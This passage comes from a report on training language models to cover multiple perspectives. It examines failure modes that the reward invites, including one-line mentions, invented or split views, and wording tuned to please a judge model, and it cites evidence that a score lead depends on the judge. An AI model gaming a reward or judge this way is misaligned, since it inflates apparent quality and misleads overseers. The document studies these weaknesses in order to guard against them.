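| One-line mentions | Visible in sample answers, effect not measured | Ratings by people who hold the view | About 3,600 ratings per model on OvertonBench |
| Invented views | Argued for, and possible under the reward formula | Validity | Someone must judge every view that isn't on the list |
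| Split viewpoints | Shown during training | Removal of duplicates | 45 comparisons for ten views, and some wrong merges |
| Wording that pleases the judge | Argued for; changing the judge can change the ranking | A second judge, then human ratings | Low for the judge, high for the people |

Even the final version of the method produced overlapping views. One sample answer is about whether it is right to steal from a corrupt government and return the money to the people it robbed. It lists 13 perspectives, including the rule of law, the right to property, the duty not to steal and the duty to uphold the law. A reader might reasonably count these four as one or two objections. The summary gives most of the 13 a single sentence, so its coverage would look high even though it develops hardly any of them.

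Removing duplicates requires a judgement about meaning that software sometimes gets wrong. When cleaning their data, Fu and colleagues used embeddings to find similar pairs, then asked a language model about each pair three times. The model agreed with human labels on 90.5% of 100 test pairs. Errors can leave duplicates or merge two different views, which hides one of them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting a view can distort systems that combine several perspectives with equal weight, just as it distorts a target of equal shares.

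Scoring the same answers with another model is a simple way to check whether a higher score is specific to one judge. On situations with ten reference perspectives, the Qwen2.5-3B model trained by Fu and colleagues scored 42.3 and *Modular Pluralism* scored 37.2. With a different inference model as the judge, the scores were 25.8 and 26.0. Fu and colleagues describe their method's advantage as consistent across judges, and it did hold in most of their comparisons, but not in this one. A five-point lead can therefore depend on the choice of judge, although this doesn't prove that training exploited the first judge, which was not the model that calculated the reward. Two judges may also share a weakness that only people's ratings would reveal.

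The checks can work against one another. A strict length limit encourages one-line mentions, while requiring a full paragraph for each view encourages longer answers. The validity check discourages invented views, but a model trained on it may also learn to avoid real opinions missing from the reference list. A developer who uses some of these checks in the reward should therefore reserve others, particularly the human ratings, for testing only.
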